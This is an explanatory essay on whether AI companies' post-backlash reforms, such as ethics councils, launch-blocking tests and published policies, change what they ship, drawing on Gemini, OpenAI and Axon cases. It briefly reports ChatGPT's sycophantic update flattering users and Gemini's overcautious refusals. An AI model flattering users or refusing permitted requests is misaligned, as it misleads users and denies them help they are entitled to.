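# Do procedural reforms after public backlash change what AI companies ship?

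## What do AI companies set up after a public backlash?

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies sometimes release something that the public finds unacceptable. Microsoft's chatbot Tay began posting racist messages within a day of its launch in 2016. Google's Gemini assistant produced pictures of dark-skinned Nazi-era soldiers in 2024. A 2025 update to OpenAI's ChatGPT made the chatbot flatter its users and feed their anger. A backlash is criticism from users, staff, journalists, campaigners or politicians that is strong enough to make the company respond in public.

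After a backlash, a company can change the product by withdrawing it, restricting it or holding back its successor. It can also announce a procedural reform, which changes who reviews, advises on or decides about products, or the written rules for doing so. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, make much the same distinction in a scheme they built from 9,705 entries in three databases of AI incidents. They classify a new ethics board or a rewritten risk policy under governance, and a disabled chatbot feature under restrictions. A company's promise never to use AI for some task also goes under governance, unless a technical restriction comes with it. The scheme relies on news reports without verifying them, so a board that never met would count the same as one that met every week.

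### From the incident to the next release

The Gemini episode followed the usual sequence in about seven months. Google added image generation to the assistant at the start of February 2024. Within three weeks users were sharing pictures of Black American Founding Fathers and a female Pope, and complaining that the tool refused to draw white people. Google switched off images of people. On 23 February a senior vice president published an apology, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). He explained that engineers had tuned the feature to show a range of people without allowing for prompts where a range made no sense, and that the model had also become overcautious. He promised "extensive testing" before the feature came back.

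Four days later, chief executive Sundar Pichai promised staff "improved launch processes, robust evals and red-teaming", according to Michigan Public's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"* (2024). ("Evals" are tests of a model's behaviour; in red-teaming, people deliberately try to make it fail.) In April, Pichai told staff in *Building for our AI future* that Google was standardising launch requirements for AI features and moving its responsible-AI researchers closer to the people who build the models. He paired these precautions with a push for speed, introducing the wider reorganisation in the same memo as a way to "help us work better and faster".

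Google brought back images of people in August, on a newer model. It offered them first to paying subscribers, in English, and ruled out photorealistic pictures of identifiable people and any depiction of minors (*New in Gemini*). Pichai had spoken of a relaunch within weeks, but it took six months. Google credited technical improvements as well as better test sets and red-teaming, and outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed. The pause, however, plainly changed what users could do, and it came before any of the new procedures.

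Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *What Comes After Harm?*, coded 1,060 AI incidents recorded up to December 2024. They found a public statement by the responsible party in 51% of them, changes to the AI system's design in 10.6%, and the end of a product or feature in 4.4%. AI companies were involved in design changes in 109 incidents but in changes of law or policy in only 29. On those figures, procedural reform is a rare response, rarer than fixing the product. Part of that gap may exist because the researchers worked mainly from news coverage and companies don't announce every internal change. Only 95 of the incidents involved a recorded public outcry, so the figures describe AI incidents in general and are weak evidence about those that drew a backlash.

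Companies also don't usually explain what they will do differently. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) reviewed 962 incidents in another database for *From Incidents to Insights* and found only five official, proactive responses from developers or deployers. The companies said they intended to learn but did not say what they were learning. OpenAI was an exception. In spring 2025, it published a long account of the update that had made ChatGPT flatter users, along with a list of process changes.

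### Four kinds of reform

An advisory council is a group of outside experts whose advice a company does not have to follow. Google formed one with eight members in March 2019 and dissolved it little more than a week later, according to O'Brien and Lerman's Associated Press report, *Tech Giants' Initiatives to Address AI Ethics Concerns Under Scrutiny*.

An oversight board also sits outside management, but it has some formal power, such as the power to make binding rulings or to require a public response from the company. The standard example is Meta's Oversight Board, which can overrule the company on individual Facebook and Instagram posts.

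Some companies publish a policy stating what they will refuse to build or release, or what conditions they will meet first. For example, Google wrote its 2018 AI Principles after staff protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone video.

An added review step is a new test, tester or approval between a product and its release. After the flattery episode, OpenAI promised to treat personality and behaviour problems as launch-blocking, meaning its own rules require staff to resolve them before release.

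Companies combine published policies with review steps. For example, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and the company tests its most advanced models against them before release.

### How a model gets from training to users

What a reform can affect depends largely on where it sits in the release process. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025) describes the company's process in unusual detail. (Sycophancy is a model's habit of flattering users and agreeing with them.) The account covers only one company, but the stages it describes are common.

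Staff start with a base model trained on a large body of text, train it further on examples of good responses, and then apply reinforcement learning. In that last step, the model writes responses, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Somebody has to choose those signals and their weights. A reviewer at this stage could ask whether a user's thumbs-up is a sound thing to reward, before anyone has a finished product to defend. A council that first sees the finished model has missed that chance. Management can also stop work at this stage. According to Gulf News' *New GPT-6 Astra model promises powerful automation with tighter safeguards*, OpenAI paused some model development for two weeks in the summer of 2026 after an incident involving two of its models.

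Next, OpenAI tests the model internally. It uses automated test sets to measure skills such as mathematics and coding, and experienced staff talk to the model in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". It runs safety tests at the same time. For its most advanced models, OpenAI also checks for severe risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and brings in red-teamers from inside and outside the company. Google (2025) describes a similar mix of evaluations for its own products, both before and after launch.

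Some tests can block a launch, while others only measure how a model behaves. In early 2025, OpenAI's blocking tests dealt mostly with harm done by malicious users, while its tests for deception and hallucination (confidently made-up facts) served mainly to track progress. A reviewer who gets a new test added achieves much more if the test is launch-blocking, because the release date then depends on the result.

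If the candidate still looks good, OpenAI runs an A/B test. It gives a small share of users the new version and compares their ratings, preferences and usage with everyone else's. This is the first evidence from real use, but it measures what people like, so it can miss harms that users enjoy. A reviewer could ask for other measurements at this stage, or for a longer trial.

The next step is sign-off, where a veto would have the most effect, though an approval is only as reliable as the questions reviewers asked. Gemini's pictures of people had passed several internal reviews, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed by SiliconANGLE (2024), but Google had not tested all the ways the feature might fail.

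A company can approve a model without releasing it to everyone. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, to a limited set of organisations some days before paying ChatGPT users, and restricted its strongest cybersecurity abilities to a small group of trusted testers. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI had earlier slowed the release for more safety testing, after judging that the model might reach the "Critical" cyber threshold in its framework. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach that threshold, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the stronger protections against harmful cyber actions that it put in place as a result. In this case, a written policy and an internal measurement changed a release before the public had seen the product.

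A reviewer who sees only major model launches would miss a lot of what reaches users, because products keep changing after launch. By May 2025 OpenAI had made five major updates in about a year to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The company publishes a system card, a document reporting a model's tests, risks and safeguards, for big launches. It expected the update that made GPT-4o flatter users to be a subtle change, so it did not announce it in advance. Undoing that update took about a day. Companies can also add new features to a model that reviewers have already cleared. Within four weeks of Astra's launch, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to the model's system card covering "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model.

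### What separates one reviewing body from another

Oversight bodies with similar names can have very different powers. Some can only advise. Others have a right to a public answer, so management can refuse a recommendation but must do so openly. A few can veto decisions or make binding ones. The legal form matters too. If a company breaks a contract with its oversight board, a court will usually award damages rather than order it to comply, whereas rights attached to a class of shares are easier to enforce. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, chose shares for its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which did not grow out of a backlash. The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026) reports that the trust can appoint a majority of the company's directors and advises its leadership on AI's risks. Trustees who disliked a particular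 launch would therefore have to work through advice or through the directors.

The reforms also differ in timing. Reviewers who see a proposal before the decision can change its design or its date. Those who hear complaints afterwards can only press for fixes, but they have far better evidence because the harm has already happened.

Employees on a review committee usually have better access to information than outsiders do. They can read test results and ask colleagues what went wrong, while outsiders depend on what the company gives them, which may be too little or too late. But employees also answer to the managers whose launch they would be delaying, and those managers can dismiss them.

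Reviewers' independence also depends on who pays and appoints them. Meta funds its board several years ahead through a trust, which makes it harder for the company to punish an unwelcome ruling by cutting the budget. Google picked the members of its 2019 council itself, and more than 2,400 employees signed a petition against one of them. *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022), an essay collection, points out that companies can also shape a debate without overruling anybody, by choosing which people to engage with and whose ideas to highlight.

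It's hard to find reviewers who both know a product well and are free to object to it, because the people who know most about it are usually paid by the company that makes it.

### Two expectations

On the hopeful view, procedural reforms make companies notice and weigh harms they would otherwise have missed. The flattery episode shows a plausible way this could happen. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but no test in its release process tracked sycophancy, so decision-makers signed off with good scores on everything they had measured. A new test, or an outsider with different experience, gives decision-makers information they didn't have.

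Companies also have a commercial reason to listen. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who had agreed to serve on Google's council, told O'Brien and Lerman that companies worry about liability and want to show that they tried their best to build products properly before releasing them. She didn't believe that Google wanted the council "just to have a poster on a wall". Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, called such efforts a positive step overall but said companies had yet to prove them in practice.

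Sceptics argue that new procedures absorb criticism while commercial decisions go on as before. This is commonly called ethics-washing, which *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) defines as using the language of ethics to reduce public scrutiny and avoid regulation that would demand real concessions. Timing helps, because a company announces a council or a review when anger is at its height, and by the time anyone could check the results, attention has moved elsewhere. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, describes ethics in such cases as a layer of communications, with product roadmaps, release cycles and partnerships shaping the actual decisions. On this view, even an ethics board full of serious people achieves little if its mandate keeps it away from the decisions that matter.

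Liz O'Sullivan, who had left the AI company Clarifai over its military work, told O'Brien and Lerman that companies seem to be "doing it for the press of it all" when they want oversight with no authority to restrain them. Etzioni also said that the chief executive decides which ethical advice to take. The two disagree about whether advice can influence an executive who is free to ignore it. A company might well make an easy fix whichever of them is right, so the best evidence comes from cases in which a reviewer's concern conflicts with a launch that the company badly wants.

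## How can a real change be told from a show of legitimacy?

Sociologists were studying procedures adopted for show in schools, hospitals and government offices decades before AI companies had ethics councils. The standard account is *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977), which argues that organisations often adopt departments, policies and procedures because the public, the courts and their peers regard these as marks of a properly run organisation. Having them brings legitimacy, meaning that outsiders accept the organisation as fit to do its work. Legitimacy brings money and a defence against charges of negligence. An organisation can get these benefits whether or not the procedure works.

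When a procedure gets in the way of the work, following it strictly would be slow and expensive, but dropping it would damage the organisation's reputation. Meyer and Rowan observed that many organisations keep the procedure but carry on working as before, which they called decoupling. Managers delegate to professionals and don't look closely at what they do. They keep goals vague and avoid collecting data on results, as when a hospital records how many patients it treats but not how many it cures. They also minimise inspection, because an inspector might notice that the work doesn't match the procedure. A decoupled AI company would have a responsible-AI team, a written policy and a completed form for every launch, but nobody there would know whether a form had ever changed a product.

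Meyer and Rowan expected the most decoupling between formal procedure and actual practice where outsiders find the output hard to judge. It is much harder for customers and governments to tell whether a chatbot has made its users lonelier than to inspect a car, so AI companies have more room than carmakers to let practice differ from procedure.

Decoupling doesn't require anyone to lie, so a broken promise is poor evidence that the company never meant to keep it. Meyer and Rowan called the confidence that ceremony generates "in no way fraudulent", since people who publicly commit to a procedure often work hard behind the scenes to make things turn out well. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, studied 17 multinational companies through 359 interviews and found that companies under identical pressures decoupled in different ways and for different reasons. Some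 did it deliberately, while in others the gap emerged as local units responded without coordination from the centre.

### Two gaps

Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguished two problems that people often confuse: staff may not follow a policy, or they may follow it faithfully without achieving the promised result. They argued that growing demands for accountability and transparency push organisations to do what their policies say, so a critic who looks only for ignored rules will miss many policies that are followed but don't work.

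OpenAI's flattery episode is an example of the gap between practice and result. Staff followed the release process, but it had no test for flattery, so stricter enforcement would not have helped. Enforcement would have been the right remedy if staff had skipped a required test.

### Ethics-washing and the opposite mistake

Critics who accuse AI companies of ethics-washing usually mean that the companies' practice doesn't match their policy. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) argues that a council or a list of principles becomes ethics-washing when the company fails to turn it into regular practice. Broad principles are among the easiest reforms to adopt without changing practice. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* notes that companies favour words such as "safety", "trust" and "responsibility" over more political talk of justice, which is harder to absorb into a company process. *Walking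 the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), based partly on 25 interviews with ethics workers, describes decoupling inside technology companies in the same terms that Meyer and Rowan used.

Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, accepts that ethics-washing happens but objects to critics who conclude that ethics is nothing more than a corporate performance, a mistake she calls ethics-bashing. She argues that moral philosophy can be used to question any practice or policy, including a company's self-regulation. Her argument does not show that any particular ethics board works, but it does count against dismissing a board only because a company set it up. A sceptic who treats every reform as fake has no way to recognise a board that stopped something harmful.

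*Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization* (2024), an interview study, found that companies often have more to gain from ethics-washing than from substantive work. It recommends measures that are harder to game, and advises against unduly punishing companies for publicising honest efforts that failed. Such punishment would make it safest for companies to publish principles but no results.

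### Evidence from boycotts and chemical plants

Companies under attack tend to talk more about their good deeds. In *Keeping up Appearances*, McDonnell and King (2013) examined 221 cases in which a publicly traded company faced a boycott reported in the American press between 1990 and 2005. The average number of press releases linking the company to a good cause, such as disaster relief or environmental protection, rose from 2.42 in the six months before the boycott to 3.37 in the six months after. They matched each company with one that faced no boycott but had a similar size, reputation and record of such claims. The average for the matched companies fell slightly, so a general trend toward good works can't explain the rise.

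None of the press releases issued after a boycott mentioned the boycott. Companies made virtuous claims at a rate about 12% higher for each additional newspaper article, but McDonnell and King found no significant change in how often companies donated money or how much. They measured what companies said, not whether companies gave in to the boycotters, so some may have changed their conduct as well. Still, if companies routinely make virtuous announcements under pressure, outsiders can learn very little from an announcement about whether a product will change. A new review board is a more serious commitment than a press release about a charity, but its announcement deserves the same caution.

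The chemical industry offers a better test, because American law required factories to report their emissions. Public opinion of the industry fell badly in the 1980s, especially after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1989 the industry's main American trade association created a programme called Responsible Care. Every member had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. Companies had to follow these practices but could decide how much to achieve. For example, a company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less office paper. Members assessed themselves, no outside check was required, and by the late 1990s the association had not expelled anyone for falling short.

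In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility with others of its size and type. Members of the programme improved no faster than non-members. In the simpler statistical models they improved more slowly, but that difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, so the study does not establish that membership made emissions worse.

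Over the same decade, the whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, so a member company could truthfully have published its own falling emissions and credited Responsible Care. Only the comparison with non-members exposes the problem. But non-members began improving faster after 1990, and King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned public attention on them. If so, Responsible Care did some good that the comparison counts against it. The study also covers only emissions, so members may have done better on accidents or worker safety.

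Companies that were dirtier than their competitors were more likely to belong. Nash finds a similar pattern among whole industries in a study of American trade associations, where environmental codes have appeared in industries that citizens and government already thought untrustworthy or unsafe. A comparison of companies that adopt reforms with companies that don't must therefore allow for the adopters having had worse problems at the start.

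King and Lenox blamed the lack of sanctions, and contrasted Responsible Care with a programme in the American nuclear power industry that another researcher had judged highly successful. The nuclear industry had fewer companies and less competition, and a government regulator backed its programme. The industry's own institute twice revealed its assessment to the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The chemical industry later moved in that direction. In 2002 its representatives told the Duke Chronicle, for *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, that it had replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification. King writes in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report credited his and Lenox's research with directly helping to improve Responsible Care.

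A trade association has less control over its members than an AI company has over its own products, so an in-house review could succeed where Responsible Care failed. The chemical study is strong evidence against trusting unenforced promises, but weaker evidence about whether a board would work if management had to follow its rulings.

### Five questions for each case

The same five questions apply to any reform, whatever the company calls it:

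1. Did a deployment decision change?
2. Did the reform come before that decision?
3. Would law, investors, cost or technical failure have produced the change anyway?
4. Did the change last once it became costly?
5. Did measured product behaviour or harm change?

A deployment decision is a decision to release, delay, alter, restrict or withdraw a product, model or feature. Meetings, reports and new job titles don't count. The most useful evidence is a launch plan from before the review and a record of what the company shipped after it.

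The order of events matters because companies often fix a product before they announce a new procedure. Google, for example, paused Gemini's generation of pictures of people before it announced new launch processes. Those processes can't have caused the pause, though they could have affected the terms on which the feature came back.

Other causes are the hardest thing to rule out. A scandal that leads to a reform also worries investors, attracts regulators and exposes faulty technology, and any of these could stop a launch on its own. Measuring the reform's effect requires knowing what the company would have shipped without it, which nobody can observe directly. Even figures on how many of the Oversight Board's recommendations Meta has implemented can't establish this, because Meta may already have planned some of the changes. The evidence is much stronger when reviewers and product managers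 disagreed in writing over a product that was legal, working and likely to make money, and the reviewers won. It also helps to find a rival that faced the same pressures but didn't adopt the reform.

A company gives up little by holding back a product that nobody else sells. It has more to lose once a competitor releases the same feature or revenue disappoints, so holding back then is much better evidence of a real commitment. If a council keeps a harmful feature off the market for eight months, users still avoid the harm during that time, even if the company later reverses the decision.

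Finally, a changed decision may make no difference to users, since a company can delay a launch by a month and then ship an identical product. Checking whether the product's behaviour changed requires measuring the same thing before and after the reform, such as how often a model endorses false statements in a fixed set of prompts. Companies often start measuring a problem only after a scandal, so there is no earlier figure for comparison.

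A reform can do well on some of these questions and badly on others. For example, a reform that stopped one launch and then lapsed had a real but temporary effect. In many cases, it will be unknown whether a reform caused a change, which is different from knowing that it did not.

### An invented example: forty launches a year

Suppose a company launches 40 products a year and its reviewers delay 3 of them. After a scandal, the company gives the reviewers a new board and new rules, and the next year they delay 4 of 40. The company could correctly announce that delays had risen by a third, but a difference of one product could easily be chance, so it wouldn't show that the reform worked.

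There were 7 delays in 80 launches, with 40 launches in each year. If the reform had no effect and the delays fell on launches at random, the chance that the later year had more delays would be exactly one half, since 7 is odd and the two years can't tie. The increase the company reported is therefore little evidence that the reform changed anything.

The rough 95% confidence interval, the range of changes reasonably compatible with the figures, is also very wide. It runs from a fall of about 10 percentage points to a rise of about 15, so the reform might have made reviewers far stricter, or laxer. Delays would have had to rise from 3 to 11 for the difference to be statistically significant (a two-sided Fisher's exact test at the 5% level). To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 7.5% to 10%, a researcher would need about 2,000 launches on each side of the reform, which at this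 company's pace would take fifty years before and fifty years after. For the same reason, a critic can't use these figures to show that the reform failed.

More launches alone wouldn't settle the question. The company may have tried riskier products in the second year, or engineers may have caused the extra delay by missing a deadline. An effective board could also lower the delay rate, because product teams would learn what it rejects and fix or abandon those features before submitting them. A fall from three delays to one could therefore mean that the board was working very well or that it had stopped trying.

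Better records would help much more than better percentages. For each launch, the company could record the planned date and design, the reviewers' written advice, the final decision and the reason for it, and what shipped. It could also log the proposals that teams withdrew. If it introduced the board in half its product divisions a year before the rest, the later divisions would provide a comparison group, like the non-members in the chemical study. The company could then test products from both halves for harmful behaviour after release.

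Internal records can make a single case convincing. Suppose memos show that management wanted to launch a product in March, reviewers objected to one feature, and the company launched in June without that feature, citing the objection. Then the reviewers almost certainly influenced that launch, even if nobody knows how often this happens.

### What the public record leaves out

Outsiders rarely get such records, so they rely on announcements, news reports, leaks and court documents. Some of the gaps in these sources make reforms look weaker than they are. When a reviewer quietly talks a manager out of a feature, the company doesn't announce it. There is even less evidence of features that employees never propose because they know the board would refuse. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024), which draws on 26 interviews, reports that even when an ethics team gets a product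 changed, it struggles to show what harm it averted. Failures, by contrast, make the news, and reporters then ask which reviewers missed them.

Company publicity, by contrast, tends to make reforms look more effective than they are. A company chooses which successes to describe, and it has little reason to mention advice it ignored or a committee that stopped meeting.

Leaks correct for some of this, but they have their own bias. Employees are more likely to contact a journalist after a bitter fight, particularly one they lost, than after a routine meeting where everyone accepted a change. A leaked memo can therefore be excellent evidence about one decision but weak evidence of how the company usually behaves.

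The choice of companies is also skewed. McDonnell and King acknowledge that newspapers cover campaigns against prominent targets more, and that their sample leaves out boycotts that got no coverage. Reporters similarly write far more about Google, Meta and OpenAI than about smaller AI developers, whose reforms may work better or worse without outsiders noticing.

Nobody knows how large these distortions are, so it would be wrong to assume they cancel out. The lack of a known veto means little if a company has never faced questions about its reviewers. But if critics have spent years calling its board powerless, the company has a strong motive to name something the board stopped. It may have commercial reasons to keep quiet, but the longer it goes without giving an example, the more likely it is that none exists.

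## What did outside ethics councils change before they collapsed?

Google and Axon both recruited outside experts to advise them on AI, and both councils collapsed publicly. Google closed its council after nine days. Axon, which makes Taser stun weapons and is the largest supplier of body cameras to American police, kept its board for four years. It followed the board's advice on one technology and overrode it on another. Axon is the more informative case because its board had only advisory power both times, so the board's formal powers can't explain the different outcomes.

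### Google's nine days

On 26 March 2019, Google's president of global affairs announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019). Its eight members included a behavioural economist, a philosopher, a former American deputy secretary of state and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Walker asked the council to consider some of the hardest questions arising under Google's AI Principles, such as face recognition and fairness in machine learning. It would meet four times that year, starting in April, and Google planned to publish a summary of its discussions. Walker didn't promise members access to any particular product, a veto or a reply from Google.

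Google employees signed a petition calling for James's removal over her views on LGBTQ people, immigrants and the environment, according to MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council*. On 4 April, Google shut down the whole council rather than drop or defend her, explaining in a note that the group "can't function as we wanted".

Google's council left no advice on record, so there is no evidence that it affected any product. It fails the first of the five questions for judging a reform, whether a deployment decision changed, so the other four don't apply. The petition affected the council but not anything Google shipped.

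Several experts who spoke to MIT Technology Review doubted that the council would have achieved much anyway. Sam Gregory, of the human rights organisation Witness, said such a group needs the power to reject projects. Irina Raicu, an ethicist at Santa Clara University, thought four meetings a year were too few to change product development. Jake Metcalf, a researcher at Data & Society, said companies are comfortable with ethics as a routine task, such as running a bias-detection tool, but terrified of ethics as a judgement that might end a product line. The council lasted only nine days, too short a time to test these views. Axon's board also had no veto and held only two full meetings a year, but its record is less bleak than these predictions.

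In its note closing the council, Google promised to "find different ways of getting outside opinions" but named no successor. That left Google with the internal review process that the council was meant to complement.

### How Axon's board worked

Axon set up its AI Ethics Board in April 2018, while it was considering face recognition for its body cameras (Segarra, 2018, *Police Body Cameras Could Get Facial Recognition Technology*). The board was more a precaution than a response to scandal, but its creation set off a backlash. A coalition including the NAACP, the ACLU and the Electronic Frontier Foundation published a letter urging Axon to be careful with AI, according to MPR News (2018). Axon had invited civil liberties and racial justice advocates to join the board, but most declined.

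The *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) describes a board that advised on AI-powered policing products but did not "formally approve particular products". By mid-2019 it had eleven members, with backgrounds in AI, privacy, civil liberties and law enforcement. Axon chose the first members, who then suggested others. It paid each member $5,000 a year plus $5,000 per full meeting, and gave $20,000 to the Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school that staffed the board and drafted its agendas. A member could earn about $15,000 a year, probably too little to make people with careers elsewhere afraid of losing the position.

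The members had much better access than most outsiders get. They signed confidentiality agreements covering unreleased products, put detailed written questions to Axon's engineers and reported that the company had never refused them information. Chief executive Rick Smith regularly attended their meetings. Axon had also agreed to operating principles that included consulting the board at the earliest possible stage of a new product. The members considered this essential because a design is easier to change before anyone has built it.

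Members of Axon's ethics council had too little time to examine everything the company sold. They concentrated on AI and received only short briefings on a new Taser and a new body camera. Axon's presentations took up much of the early meetings, and in one case members learned about a product shortly before they were due to discuss it.

### Face recognition: the advice Axon took

The board spent more of its first year on face recognition than on anything else. Its main concern was face matching, in which software compares a face with a database to identify the person. It strongly supported software that only finds faces in footage so that police can blur them before releasing a video, because the cost of blurring can keep body camera footage from the public.

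The members considered three uses they expected to be relatively uncontroversial: identifying a driver who had forgotten her licence, finding missing people whose families had registered them, and spotting people on a short most-wanted list. All three raised more problems than they had expected. Asking for the driver's consent, for example, might offer little protection, because people often feel unable to refuse a police officer. A list of people with open warrants would mostly contain people wanted for minor offences.

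In June 2019 the board concluded that face matching was not reliable enough to justify its use on body cameras. The technology made many errors when the camera was moving in poor light, and it performed worse on people of colour, women and young people. The members wanted far greater accuracy and equal performance across groups before they would reconsider. They also said that developers should have evidence of real benefits, and that no jurisdiction should adopt the technology without an open, democratic process.

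Axon's AI ethics board asked the company to commit to not developing face matching products at all, whether for its cameras or for its online evidence system. Axon agreed, according to the Policing Project's *First Report of the Axon AI Ethics Board*. CEO Rick Smith's statement, quoted by Complex, was narrower, saying that Axon would not be "commercializing face matching products on our body cameras at this time". That wording left room for research, and Smith (2025) wrote in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras* that the company had continued "controlled, lab-based research" in the years since.

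The board made its recommendation before Axon decided, and Smith cited it when he announced the decision. It's much less clear that Axon would have sold the product without the recommendation. Axon had told the board that none of its staff were working on adding face matching to a product. Smith also gave technological limitations as a reason, and the board noted that a camera's battery couldn't power continuous face scanning through a full shift. The advice ruled out an option that Axon had been openly considering, which is a smaller achievement than stopping a finished product.

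Axon's closest competitor also held back. Motorola Solutions could add face recognition to police body cameras but has "intentionally abstained" from using it to proactively identify people, according to an Associated Press report in Sentinel Colorado. The same report says pressure from civil liberties advocates and a wider debate about racial injustice helped push Axon and larger technology companies to pause face recognition sales to police. Axon might well have waited even without a board. The board most likely contributed by making the refusal earlier and more public, and by setting written conditions that anyone could later compare with the company's conduct.

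A less famous decision may be better evidence of the board's influence. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), former members wrote that Axon had withdrawn a new software tool for collecting data from social media sites. Withdrawing an existing tool is a bigger concession than declining to build one. But the members mentioned the withdrawal in half a sentence, without giving a date or saying what Axon had planned, and they had an obvious interest in showing that their work had mattered.

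They also took credit for Axon's support for legislation on automated licence plate readers, the subject of the board's second report. Axon was considering entering that market when The ALI Adviser covered the report, and it began selling fixed plate readers in 2025. A company can support legal limits on a technology and still sell it, so the sales don't contradict the members' claim, but they do show how little such support commits a company to giving up.

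### The Taser drone: the advice Axon overrode

Axon's ethics board spent more than a year considering a police drone armed with a Taser, according to The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023). Axon proposed a small pilot study in which police would use the drone only where it might save an officer from firing a gun. The board voted 8–4 against the pilot in spring 2022. Knowing that Axon could ignore the vote, members also specified the controls that a responsible pilot would need, and they began writing a public report.

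On 2 June, less than ten days after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Smith announced a far more ambitious plan. Axon would develop Taser drones to stop mass shootings, and schools and other public places would install them in advance, much as they install sprinklers. Government Fleet's *Axon Developing TASER Drone for Active Shooter Response* (2022) reported that cameras and other sensors would feed information to responders.

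The board had never discussed using the drone against mass shooters, and for years it had warned Axon against the real-time, persistent surveillance that the new plan depended on. Barry Friedman, a law professor who had chaired the board, told The Markup that he had "begged" Smith, the chief executive, not to announce the plan before consulting the board, as the operating principles required. This fits the research on decoupling, since Axon had a formal policy of early consultation but didn't follow it when Smith was in a hurry.

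Smith argued in Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* that the drone could save lives and that the idea belonged in the public debate about school safety. The argument for some kind of armed drone was worth taking seriously, and four board members had voted for the pilot. Axon later estimated that police could have used a drone instead of lethal force in 57% of fatal police shootings, though it didn't share the analysis when The Markup asked about it. The board objected to the announcement partly on procedural grounds, because members had debated a limited experiment and Axon then promoted something much larger that they had never seen.

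Axon gave up little by taking the board's advice in 2019. It had no face matching product to abandon, the hardware wasn't ready, and civil rights groups were watching. The drone, however, was chief executive Smith's own cause, and he had described a similar system in a 2019 book, *The End of Killing*. Neither an 8–4 vote nor a written promise to consult stopped him. This fits Oren Etzioni's remark that the chief executive decides which ethical advice to take.

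### What the resignations bought

On 6 June, nine of the board's 12 members resigned, writing that they had "lost faith in Axon's ability to be a responsible partner". By 8 June Axon had paused development, according to Government Fleet's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022). The board's private vote had failed to prevent the announcement, but a public revolt accompanied a halt within days. The resignations probably contributed a great deal to the pause, though people outside the board were also criticizing the plan. Axon also gave up little by pausing, because it had no drone ready to sell.

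Axon remained interested in Taser drones. In April 2023 it said it was exploring "less-lethal robotic payloads" over a longer period, and in July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots. Some of Sky-Hero's machines carried a device that could distract people with a noise as loud as a semi-automatic rifle. Axon also reported that it had not shipped a Taser drone to any customer, and in September 2023 a spokesperson told The Markup that it had nothing for sale but was still exploring the concept. The weapon therefore stayed off the market for at least 15 months after the pause began. These statements don't show what happened after 2023, or whether Axon could have had a working product by then without the pause.

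Axon's wider drone business has grown substantially. In November 2026 it agreed to invest $1.2 billion in the American drone maker Skydio (SecurityInfoWatch, *Axon to Invest $1.2B in Skydio, Gain Exclusive Public Safety Distribution Rights*, 2026). The deal makes Axon the only distributor of Skydio drones to police in the United States and Canada. Police send these drones to emergencies, and Axon says agencies using the system have cut their response times to priority calls by as much as 65% (Roebuck, *Axon to become exclusive distributor of Skydio drones to police*, 2026). The deal doesn't break the 2022 pause, because these drones film emergencies rather than shoot people with Tasers. It does give Axon many more aircraft and customers if it ever revives the Taser drone.

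Another supplier has taken a similar product into schools, so even a permanent refusal by Axon would not have kept armed drones out of them. At least three American states were due to receive drones in 2026 that carry pepper spray and can smash windows and ram an attacker, according to Tyson (2026), in *Three US states to deploy 60mph drones armed with pepper spray*.

Axon's accounts show no sign that the resignations hurt its business. Revenue rose from $1,187 million in 2022 to $2,780 million in 2025, according to Axon's figures for shareholders (Axon, 2026). Sales might have grown faster without the dispute, but customers clearly did not leave en masse. Police agencies pay for Axon's products, although the board had spent years telling the company that its real customer was the community, not the police. A resignation addressed to the public therefore puts pressure on Axon only if the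 public can influence those agencies or Axon's investors.

One investor, the Jubitz Family Foundation, which promotes nonviolence, put forward a shareholder proposal to end development of the drones. The foundation pointed out that Axon had failed to seek meaningful input from either its ethics board or its Community Advisory Coalition before Smith announced them. The coalition was a reform that the board had won.

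The members who resigned also lost the ability to question Axon's engineers and see products that the company hadn't announced. They could still publish, and in January 2023 a group of them issued a report on Taser drones. They called for accuracy and safety thresholds, approval by local lawmakers and a human decision behind every use of force. A board can resign en masse only once, and the company then chooses who replaces it.

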